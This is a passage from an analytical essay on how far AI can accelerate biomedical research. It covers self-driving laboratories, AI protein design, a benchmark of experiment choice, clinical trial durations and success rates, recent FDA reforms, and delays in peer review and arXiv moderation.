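Another problem, as Hebenstreit and colleagues point out, is that many published figures measure throughput. One mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, in batches of 16. At half a day each by hand, they would have taken 344 days, so the robot was about 43 times faster. But its 43 batches averaged about four and a half hours each, so a single experiment took roughly as long as it would have taken a chemist. The robot was faster overall because it ran experiments side by side and worked through the night, which helps only if the project needs hundreds of similar experiments.

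Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the future speedups to a project of their own. These projects had lasted six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments. One pointed out that a study of an effect three months after treatment has to last three months. All seven who rated experiment design thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for it. The researchers found large speedups more believable for paperwork. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is tiny, but the researchers were judging real projects whose timelines they knew.

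According to the literature, automated laboratories are also expensive, hard to repair remotely, and awkward for academic groups that keep changing direction. Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so AI models have few to learn from.

The estimates leave out the possibility of AI replacing some experiments with simulations or reducing the number a project needs. Either would lower the minimum time a project takes, and self-driving laboratories are already designed to reduce the number of experiments.

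### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and robots run it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robotic system for drug discovery, and lists later uses in catalysts, materials and protein engineering.

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and can vary the temperature, the time and the ratio of ingredients. With ten settings for each, there are 1,000 combinations. Robots run a few of them, and a statistical model uses the results to predict the yield of every other combination and how uncertain each prediction is. Software then picks the next experiment, the robots run it, an instrument measures the yield, and the model updates its predictions.

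The choice involves a trade-off. One combination might have a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 2 points, and another 55%, give or take 15. The first is the safer bet, but the second could turn out much better and would teach the model more. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as a score for each possible experiment:

score = expected usefulness + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

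The weights η, λ and κ set how much information, cost and risk matter. The software runs whichever experiment scores highest.

Newer systems have a language model control the software and the protocols. This reduces programming, but mistakes are more serious than they would be in a written report, because a wrong command to a robot can break equipment or waste scarce material.

### More experiments, fewer experiments and confirmed results

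Reports of fast robotic laboratories often give the number of experiments per day. *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites a system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, whereas chemists working by hand rarely manage more than about ten organic reactions a day. The comparison isn't very informative, since making a film and synthesizing an organic compound take different amounts of work. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that such reports also state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and how much is lost to failures and retries.

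Retries can greatly reduce the number of experiments completed in a night. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent planning a night of chemistry had 10.8 hours and expected each experiment to take up to an hour. It calculated an upper bound of about 12 valid experiments but planned for 8 to 10, because some measurements would fail their quality check and each retry would use another slot. If several failed, it expected only 5 to 8.

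Algorithms that choose experiments can also reduce the number a project needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared such algorithms with a reference strategy. The median acceleration factor was 6, so an algorithm might need 20 experiments where the reference strategy needed 120. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables. It could be much smaller over an experienced chemist than over a simple strategy such as choosing experiments at random.

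Needing fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose software needs only 20 of 120 possible experiments but waits for each result before choosing the next. If each experiment takes a day, those 20 take 20 days, while a laboratory that runs 20 at once can finish all 120 in six days. With human cells that need 20 days to grow, the software's approach takes 400 days and the laboratory's takes 120. Choosing experiments in batches is a compromise, because the software then has fewer results to base each choice on.

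The best recent figure for time to a result comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* reports that the team tested 30 catalysts in two hours and found a record-performing one in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. That would be a twelvefold speedup, but nobody ran the conventional search for comparison. Testing probably took up little of the five weeks, since equipment that tests 30 catalysts in two hours could test 360 in a day.

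Confirming a result can take much longer than producing it. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports that A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley Lab, made 36 target compounds in 17 days, or about two a day. A-Lab's original paper appeared in 2023, and according to *The Calibration Turn*, a later correction in *Nature* means the run should count as making its target compounds, not as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. The 17 days don't include the slow work of identifying exactly what the robot made and checking whether anyone had made it before.

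### What AI companies have done in laboratories

Anthropic has concentrated on setup. Laboratory instruments from different manufacturers usually can't communicate, and Anthropic says connecting them typically takes weeks or months of specialist work. Its Model Hardware Standard gives each instrument a driver, a piece of software that accepts simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature". The driver also gives an AI agent a description of the machine, including its safety limits. Anthropic reports connecting the instruments then takes hours or minutes.

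How much this speeds up research depends on how often a laboratory changes its equipment. If a group spends six weeks connecting instruments and then uses them for a year, removing the six weeks makes the work only 1.1 times faster. A group that has to reconnect its instruments for every two weeks of experiments would work four times faster. The standard could therefore be most useful to academic groups, which have found automation too inflexible.

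Early users have also reported faster experiments. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent ran dose-response tests, which measure how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance, about three times faster than before. But at Genentech, a biotechnology company, researchers had to tell Claude that errors in a protein test came from foam in the samples, not a software bug, and someone had to correct the problem physically. The standard also doesn't work with instruments that have no programming interface.

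OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that, for each of five targets, some of the models' protein designs bound to the target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%.

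At a 10.9% success rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each one that binds, compared with about five at 19%. The difference affects cost more than time, because laboratories can test many designs together and need another round only if none of them binds. If every design has the same independent chance of success, the chance of finding no binder in a batch of 20 is 10% at the lower rate and 1.5% at the higher one.

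GPT-6 did much better when it modified proteins that already worked. About 70% of 182 redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, bound their targets, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. Binding is only an early step, and further experiments have to show whether a protein changes what its target does and whether it is stable and safe.

Computer scores can't replace these tests. On a computational design benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But when describing its earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI acknowledged that such evaluations are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins.

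A discovery made entirely on computers can leave most of the biological work undone. About 950 of Anthropic's AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts don't know what the system does. More agents would produce more candidates like this one, but many laboratories already have a backlog of untested ideas.

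### Whether AI can choose the right experiment

When each test takes weeks, choosing the wrong one wastes weeks of work. Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that even a well-chosen biomedical test gives only part of the answer.

*To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026) considers a future in which AI becomes faster, more knowledgeable and more reliable but keeps roughly today's mix of abilities. TsviBT expects such AI to speed up some biology tasks 10 or 100 times, but others, such as novel experiment design and conceptual understanding, only a little. If that is right, AI would save a great deal of desk work without much reducing the number of 20-day waits a project needs.

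*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) supports the pessimistic half of this. It gave AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records, with the evidence available at the time but not what the laboratory decided. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria overall, but no agent met more than 9% of those on experiment design. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

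In one task, a compound that killed cells had also set off a strong early signal inside them, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75% when an added sentence told it to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a correlate. Similar hints corrected its main decision in all five cases that Reilly and colleagues tried.

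Optimists can reasonably take the hints as evidence that the models already know enough biology and need only better training to use it. But whoever wrote each hint knew the right answer and which evidence the agent had neglected, and nobody would know either in a new project. The grading also treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, though another choice might have worked just as well. Reilly and colleagues work for a startup that offers to produce this kind of data for AI developers, so they benefit if the problem looks serious and fixable.

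The larger disagreement is about what kind of AI to expect. Amodei assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in his forecast for biology, while TsviBT deliberately assumes no such advance. Amodei also attributes more than half of all progress in biology to broadly useful tools, and a better tool could remove some of the waiting as well as the work around it.

McCarty thinks researchers could speed up the biology itself. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a salt marsh, doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. Using it for cloning, or copying DNA without cells, could take a day or two off many experiments. Neither method would make human cells divide faster, so experiments that depend on those cells would need a different solution.

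The most ambitious one is a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. A group could then try thousands of gene edits in simulation and grow real cells only for the most promising. McCarty supports the goal but doubts that computation alone can reach it. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, and hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have no known function. Filling those gaps will take many more experiments on real cells, which are limited by how fast the cells grow.

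## Clinical trials and drug approval

Even a perfect model of a cell would not show whether a drug helps patients. Companies find that out in clinical trials, which usually take longer than all the laboratory work before them.

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. The company looks for a molecule that acts on the target and tests it in animals. Phase I trials test its safety and dosage in a small group of people. Phase II trials test whether it shows signs of working in patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, the company applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

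### From target to approval

Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that discovery takes about 4.5 years and the remaining tests before the first trial take another year. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) analysed 406,038 clinical trial records, covering more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015, in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. The newer success rates below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The review times are the FDA's targets for priority and standard applications.

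| Stage | Typical duration | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal testing | 5.5 years | |
| Phase I | 1.6 years | 47% |
| Phase II | 2.9 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 3.8 years | 55% |
| FDA review | 8 to 12 months | 92% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs enter trials for each one that reaches the market. Three years earlier the figure was 7.9%, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). Wong and colleagues estimated 13.8%, but they covered earlier years and assumed that a drug passed any trial missing from its record.

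The Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three-year period. The drop isn't all bad, because Norstella attributes part of it to companies measuring biological effects earlier and dropping weak drugs sooner. But success rates also fell in Phases II and III, where dropping weak drugs earlier should have prevented a decline.

The median time from Phase I to approval was 10 years in 2025, according to the health data company IQVIA (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. These changes partly reflect which drugs happen to finish in a given year. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, gives 11 to 16 years for the longer path from the first patent or first human subject to launch.

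For part of the decade a drug spends in development, no trial is running. Drug Store News reports that these gaps between trials typically added 17 months, down from 32 months in 2022. They lengthened again in 2025, according to Roland.

### Why trials take so long

The table divides a Phase III trial of median length, about 46 months, into four parts. The durations are invented, although the 16 months of recruitment match IQVIA's median for 2025.

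| Part of the trial | Months | What mainly determines the length |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up hospitals and clinics | 6 | Administration: contracts, ethics approval, staff training |
| Recruiting patients | 16 | Statistics, which sets how many patients the trial needs, and administration, which affects how fast they join |
| Following the last patient | 18 | Biology: how long the outcome takes to occur |
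| Checking and analysing the data | 6 | Administration |

If AI halved the time taken by everything except the follow-up, this trial would take 32 months, a speedup of 1.4. If those other parts took no time, the trial would still take 18 months. The minimum duration is much shorter for an antibiotic trial, which can measure whether patients recover within weeks. A trial that measures survival in early-stage cancer may have a minimum of several years.

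Administrative improvements could probably save the most time in recruitment. The median enrolment period rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, even though trials had slightly fewer participants and fewer eligibility rules. IQVIA attributes the increase largely to the number of cancer trials. AI can search medical records for eligible patients, but it can't increase their number. If AI also leads to more drugs being tested for the same cancer, those trials will compete for the same patients, and each could take longer to fill.

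The delays between trials are easier to shorten. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, writes in Applied Clinical Trials that late decisions and poor preparation for the next phase can cancel out the benefits of a well-run trial, and he expects AI to help with both. IQVIA sells services that coordinate trials, so it benefits if companies agree. Removing 17 months of gaps from a 10-year development process would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

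Regulatory review takes time partly because reviewers must read the application and inspect factories. They may also ask for another trial if the evidence is too weak or the patients were not followed for long enough. Problems with the product can add years. The antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months from its first trial to European approval, partly because an earlier applicant withdrew and the manufacturing process needed repeated changes.

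### Faster discovery with the same trials

Suppose a drug requires 4.5 years of discovery, one year of animal testing, and 10 years of trials and review, for a total of 15.5 years. If AI cuts discovery to six months and nothing else changes, the total falls to 11.5 years, a speedup of 1.35 times. Instant discovery would raise the speedup to only 1.41 times.

A higher success rate can bring forward the first effective treatment for a disease, although it doesn't shorten the development of a drug that would have succeeded anyway. Suppose a company works on one drug at a time, and each failure comes at the end of Phase II, five years after trials begin. A failed attempt then takes 10.5 years today and 6.5 years with AI-accelerated discovery.

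| Scenario | Failures before the first success | Years until approval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 36.5 | 1.0 |
| Faster discovery | 2 | 24.5 | 1.5 |
| Faster discovery, better choice of drug | 1 | 18 | 2.0 |
| Faster discovery, first drug works | 0 | 11.5 | 3.2 |

Drug companies test many drugs in parallel, so a failure doesn't always delay the next attempt, and a higher success rate would mainly mean more approvals. Doubling Phase II success from 28% to 56% would raise the number of approvals from about 7 to about 13 for every 100 drugs entering trials. The one-at-a-time calculation fits diseases such as Alzheimer's better, because researchers may need the result of one large trial before they know what to try next.

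### Why predictive accuracy matters more than numbers

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a series of decisions made with imperfect tests. In the model, a company advances the candidates whose laboratory scores exceed a cut-off, although those scores only partly predict effects in patients. Because very few candidates would work in people, even a modest error in the test lets through many that won't.

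As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose that 1 in 100 drug candidates would succeed in patients, that test scores and true effects both follow bell curves, and that a company sends the ten highest-scoring candidates to trials.

| Candidates tested | Correlation between test and patients | Expected successes among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
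| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates. In the last row, the company tests ten times as many candidates with a slightly worse test and ends up with fewer successes than before. Scannell and Bosley suspect that something like this contributed to Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar. They suggest that a laboratory model that predicts patients' responses well leads to good drugs, and researchers then have less reason to keep working on that disease. The remaining diseases disproportionately have poor models. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the predictive accuracy of most laboratory models over time.

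AI can therefore contribute in two ways. A system that designs more molecules to pass the existing tests moves a company from the first row to the second. A system that predicts what happens in patients moves the company to the third row, and also avoids using hospital capacity to test drugs that don't work.

There is good evidence that better prediction is possible. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to launch if human genetics linked their target to the disease. But an AI model that learns directly from clinical results has few examples. Citeline's dataset for 2014 to 2023 contains 10,954 combinations of a drug and a disease, most of them failures, and companies often publish little about why a drug failed. New examples arrive only as trials finish.

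### How far AI-discovered drugs have got

One of the most closely watched cases is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company says it went from target to candidate in about 18 months, compared with 4.5 years in the Eli Lilly model.

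The next stages took much longer. Phase I began in early 2022. A later Phase IIa trial in China, run mainly to check safety, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group, according to results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Those groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

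Insilico Medicine announced a Phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and reported in September that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Rentosertib took about four and a half years from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase III. If Phase III takes the median 3.8 years and review takes another year, regulators could approve the drug in 2031, about 12 years after the project began. That is close to the 11.5 years in the scenario where AI speeds up only discovery.

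*Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) also reports signs of a wider benefit, based on six "ageing clocks", formulas that estimate biological age from proteins in the body. Nobody yet knows whether a drug that lowers such an estimate helps people live longer or avoid disease.

The company calls its trial the first Phase III trial of a drug made with generative AI. Under a broader definition of AI, other drugs reached Phase III earlier. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib came from a search that combined physics simulations with machine learning, and its owner, Takeda, reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025.

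Some drugs chosen with AI have also failed. The company Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to pick an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans after a year suggested a possible benefit for patients on the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis which found that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered clinical trials since 2015 and that 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. Of the molecules that had completed Phase I, almost 90% were successful, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. The Phase II success rate was about 40%, similar to the historical rate.

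More recent data show the same pattern. Roland reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. Their Phase II success rate was no better, and too few had reached Phase III to compare. If AI had only been helping weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. They didn't, so the Phase I gain is probably real progress, although the sample is small.

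If Phase I success rose from 47% to 75% across the industry and later rates stayed the same, overall success would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a large improvement in output, but the main obstacle would still be Phase II, where drugs mostly fail because the idea about the disease was wrong. Critics cited in the cancer review add that many AI projects work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. Some of the Phase I advantage might therefore come from choosing easier problems.

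### Strong drugs and quick outcomes

Trials can go much faster than average. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* covers ten years of European approvals. The median medicine took 7.3 years from first trial to approval, but the COVID-19 vaccines from Janssen and from BioNTech and Pfizer each took eight months.

Some of that speed came from removing administrative delays. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped their trial phases, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Companies could develop other drugs this way if someone accepted the cost and financial risk. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which viral protein to target.

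The rest of the speed came from how widely the virus was spreading. The main result of the Pfizer trial was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group, among about 43,000 participants. These cases accumulated within months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many people.

Amodei uses the vaccines to support a more general claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but attributes much of their length to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work. The usual formula for the size of a trial supports him. For a conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

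patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the average effect of the drug divided by the standard deviation between patients. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients. The table assumes that a trial recruits 25 patients a month and follows each for a year.

| Effect size (d) | Patients in both groups | Months to recruit | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 32 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 8 | 20 |
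| 0.8 | 50 | 2 | 14 |

A trial of a drug with four times the effect finishes in about a third of the time. After that, most of the remaining time is the year of follow-up, which a stronger drug shortens only if its benefit also appears earlier. Safety requirements also limit how small and short testing can be. For long-term treatments of conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year, so a 50-patient trial would not be enough however well the drug worked.

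Amodei thinks trials and approval could take about a year for a drug that works well. With 1.5 years of discovery and animal testing, the whole path would take 2.5 years instead of 15.5, a sixfold speedup. His case therefore depends much more on AI finding much better drugs than on how quickly it finds them.

Trials seem to be shorter when research on a drug's target is more mature. *Timelines of translational science* compared drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. Drugs that entered trials after research on their target had matured spent an average of 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. The comparison includes only drugs that succeeded, but the three-year difference is as large as the time most proposed administrative changes would save. AI could help shorten trials if it made research on targets mature faster.

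### Earlier measures and flexible designs

A surrogate endpoint is an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway has let companies sell drugs based on surrogate endpoints while they run a further trial to confirm the benefit, as BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains.

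The leukaemia drug imatinib is the best example of this approach working. In 2001, less than three years after its first trial, the FDA approved it because it restored patients' blood counts. National death rates from the disease then fell as doctors adopted it. A more recent example is the lung cancer drug adagrasib, which spent only 2.9 years in clinical development.

Adagrasib is an outlier, though. It appears in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, which covers rare-disease drugs approved in the United States between 2020 and 2023. The median development time was 7.2 years for drugs in the FDA's fast-track or breakthrough programmes and 8.2 years for the rest. The FDA chooses promising drugs for these programmes, so the programmes may not have caused even that one-year difference.

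Adaptive trials also shorten the process. Under rules fixed in advance, researchers can change the trial as results arrive, such as by dropping a treatment that isn't working or recruiting more patients. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals. About 100 days after it began, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. This speed was possible because the paperwork was simple, a huge number of patients were available, and the outcome, death within 28 days, could be measured quickly.

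In other cases, the benefit may be more successful drugs rather than faster trials. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* considers how costs would change if adaptive designs raised Phase III success from 63% to between 70% and 80%. That would mean 11% to 27% more successful drugs from the same number of Phase III programmes. However, the higher success rate is an assumption, and it relies heavily on trials recruiting extra patients when the early effect looks smaller than expected, which would make those trials take longer.

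### Recent changes at the FDA

In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers that would shorten its review from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting unmet medical needs or lowering prices. By November 2026, it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and a new weight-loss pill.

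Saving eight months can matter enormously to a patient who needs one of these drugs, but it shortens a 15.5-year path by less than 5%. Review is the easiest stage for a government to shorten, but there isn't much time there to save.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the programme's one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reports. Critics also asked whether companies that had met President Trump's demands on drug prices got preferential treatment. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. Nobody has received a new voucher since Commissioner Marty Makary left the agency in May. The FDA also has more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI produces more drugs ready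 for review, a shortage of reviewers could slow a stage that is now relatively quick.

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced another reform in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The FDA would normally require one convincing trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. They estimate that one such trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Under the usual statistical standard, an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in two.

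Suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage, half of them useless, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Requirement | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.3 | 405 |
| One successful trial | 12.5 | 450 |

Requiring one trial instead of two lets through about 12 more useless drugs and 45 more effective ones. Prasad and Makary think the real risk of approving useless drugs is lower, because modern drugs come with evidence about how they work. They may still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial relies on a surrogate endpoint. Their argument is strongest for drugs like imatinib and weakest for drugs with small effects on poorly understood diseases, where a second trial adds the most information.

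The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials may save more money than time, since companies can run two trials side by side. Over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). AJMC notes that the change will most affect drugs for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial before. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, but Worst Pills, Best Pills points out that they cite no evidence for it. Trials planned under the new default will take years to produce approvals, so its effect on approval numbers can't be measured yet.

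For some very rare diseases, the FDA is moving away from conventional trials. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism framework" for therapies tailored to individual patients. When only a handful of people have a particular mutation, there are too few patients for a large trial. The framework could remove this bottleneck for them, but it doesn't help with diseases that affect millions.

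### What faster trials can miss

Drugs sometimes improve a surrogate but harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial called CAST then tested two of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

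Accelerated approval can also leave an ineffective drug on sale for years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, based on a trial in which fewer women gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. In cases like this, the slow step still happens, but after approval, while patients are taking the drug.

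Even excellent trials can miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 people who take a drug in trials suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. About 22,000 people received Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine in its main trial. The vaccine was later found to cause a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly four people per million doses, so the expected number of cases in the trial was about 0.1. Only mass vaccination could have revealed the disorder. AI that scans health records might detect such a harm sooner after launch, but only after enough people have taken the drug.

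Other harms take time to appear. The painkiller Vioxx reached the market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a three-year trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. The increase appeared only after 18 months of use, so a larger trial lasting only six months would probably not have shown it.

Drugs whose benefits appear slowly raise the same difficulty. A drug to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds might need ten years to show an effect. A blood test that predicted dementia could cut later trials to a year or two, but researchers would first have to show that a drug that improves the test result also prevents the disease. They could look for that link in stored blood from earlier long trials if at least one of the drugs in those trials had worked.

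## Peer review, checking and coordination

After an experiment or a trial ends, other scientists still have to check the result and decide whether to build on it. In the hypothetical 52-week project, review and coordination took ten weeks with or without AI. In practice, faster research can make this stage longer, because every extra paper needs reviewers.

### Seventeen weeks for twelve hours of work

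In peer review, a journal editor asks a few specialists to report on a paper's faults, and the authors then revise it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* cites studies in which the process took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. The 17-week figure comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), which analysed 3,500 accounts that authors submitted to a website between 2013 and 2016. Accepted papers went through two rounds on average, and the 17 weeks exclude the time authors spent revising.

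Over two rounds, a reviewer therefore works about 12 hours, less than 2% of the working hours in 17 weeks. Halving that work would directly save only six hours. The rest of the time is spent waiting, and reviewers don't cause all of it. Editors took 12 days on average to reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, though they can often decide from the abstract alone. Huisman and Smits cite a study in which paying reviewers cut the median time to a first decision from 90 days to 70.

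These accounts aren't a representative sample, and they are about a decade old. *The Peer Review Process*, a more recent review article, finds that delays have worsened since the COVID-19 pandemic.

Finding reviewers can take weeks by itself. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a new form of review on 18 biomedical manuscripts. A third of all invitations succeeded, but the rate was only 8.6% among people who had no connection to the project and no personal note from a colleague. If an editor needs three reviewers and invites three people at a time, giving each group a week to answer, the search takes about three weeks at the first rate and about 12 weeks at the second.

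Journal review doesn't always delay the next project. Authors can post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before review, and the biomedical paper cites an average gap of 199 days between preprint and publication. If other groups are willing to build on the preprint, that gap doesn't delay their work. The authors may still need the published paper for a job or a grant.

### Why delays rise so steeply

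Preprints have to pass a check as well. arXiv, the largest preprint server, relies on volunteer moderators to screen what people submit. Suppose one moderator can check 100 papers a month. In the textbook queue from the earlier example of a shared facility, the average time from submission to decision, in months, is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Papers arriving a month | Spare capacity | Average time to a decision | Time to clear 20 extra papers |
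|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.6 days | 12 days |
| 80 | 20 | 1.5 days | 1 month |
| 95 | 5 | 6 days | 4 months |
| 99 | 1 | 30 days | 20 months |

The last column shows why the delay rises so steeply. After an unusually busy week, the moderator can work through the backlog only with the capacity left over from handling new papers. Going from 80 papers a month to 95 increases the work by 19% but quadruples the average delay.

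If AI halves the time each check takes, the moderator can handle 200 papers a month. With 95 arriving, the same formula gives an average delay of about seven hours instead of six days, a far larger gain than Amdahl's formula would predict from a twofold task speedup. But if AI also doubles the number of papers to 190, the average delay is three days.

### Submissions at arXiv

Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. If the moderators had been busy 60% of the time in 2024, and their number and speed had not changed, the 2026 submissions would have exceeded their capacity by 18%. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

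Boboris writes that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and that AI has put it in doubt. On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap is working. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so large teams can take turns submitting.

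Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets the moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record, when researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days. This description is fair, but without a cap the moderators' time would still limit the flow, and a backlog would grow. With a cap, some papers wait with their authors instead, and the authors probably know which two are most worth submitting. The cap is hardest on a researcher who has five good results in a month.

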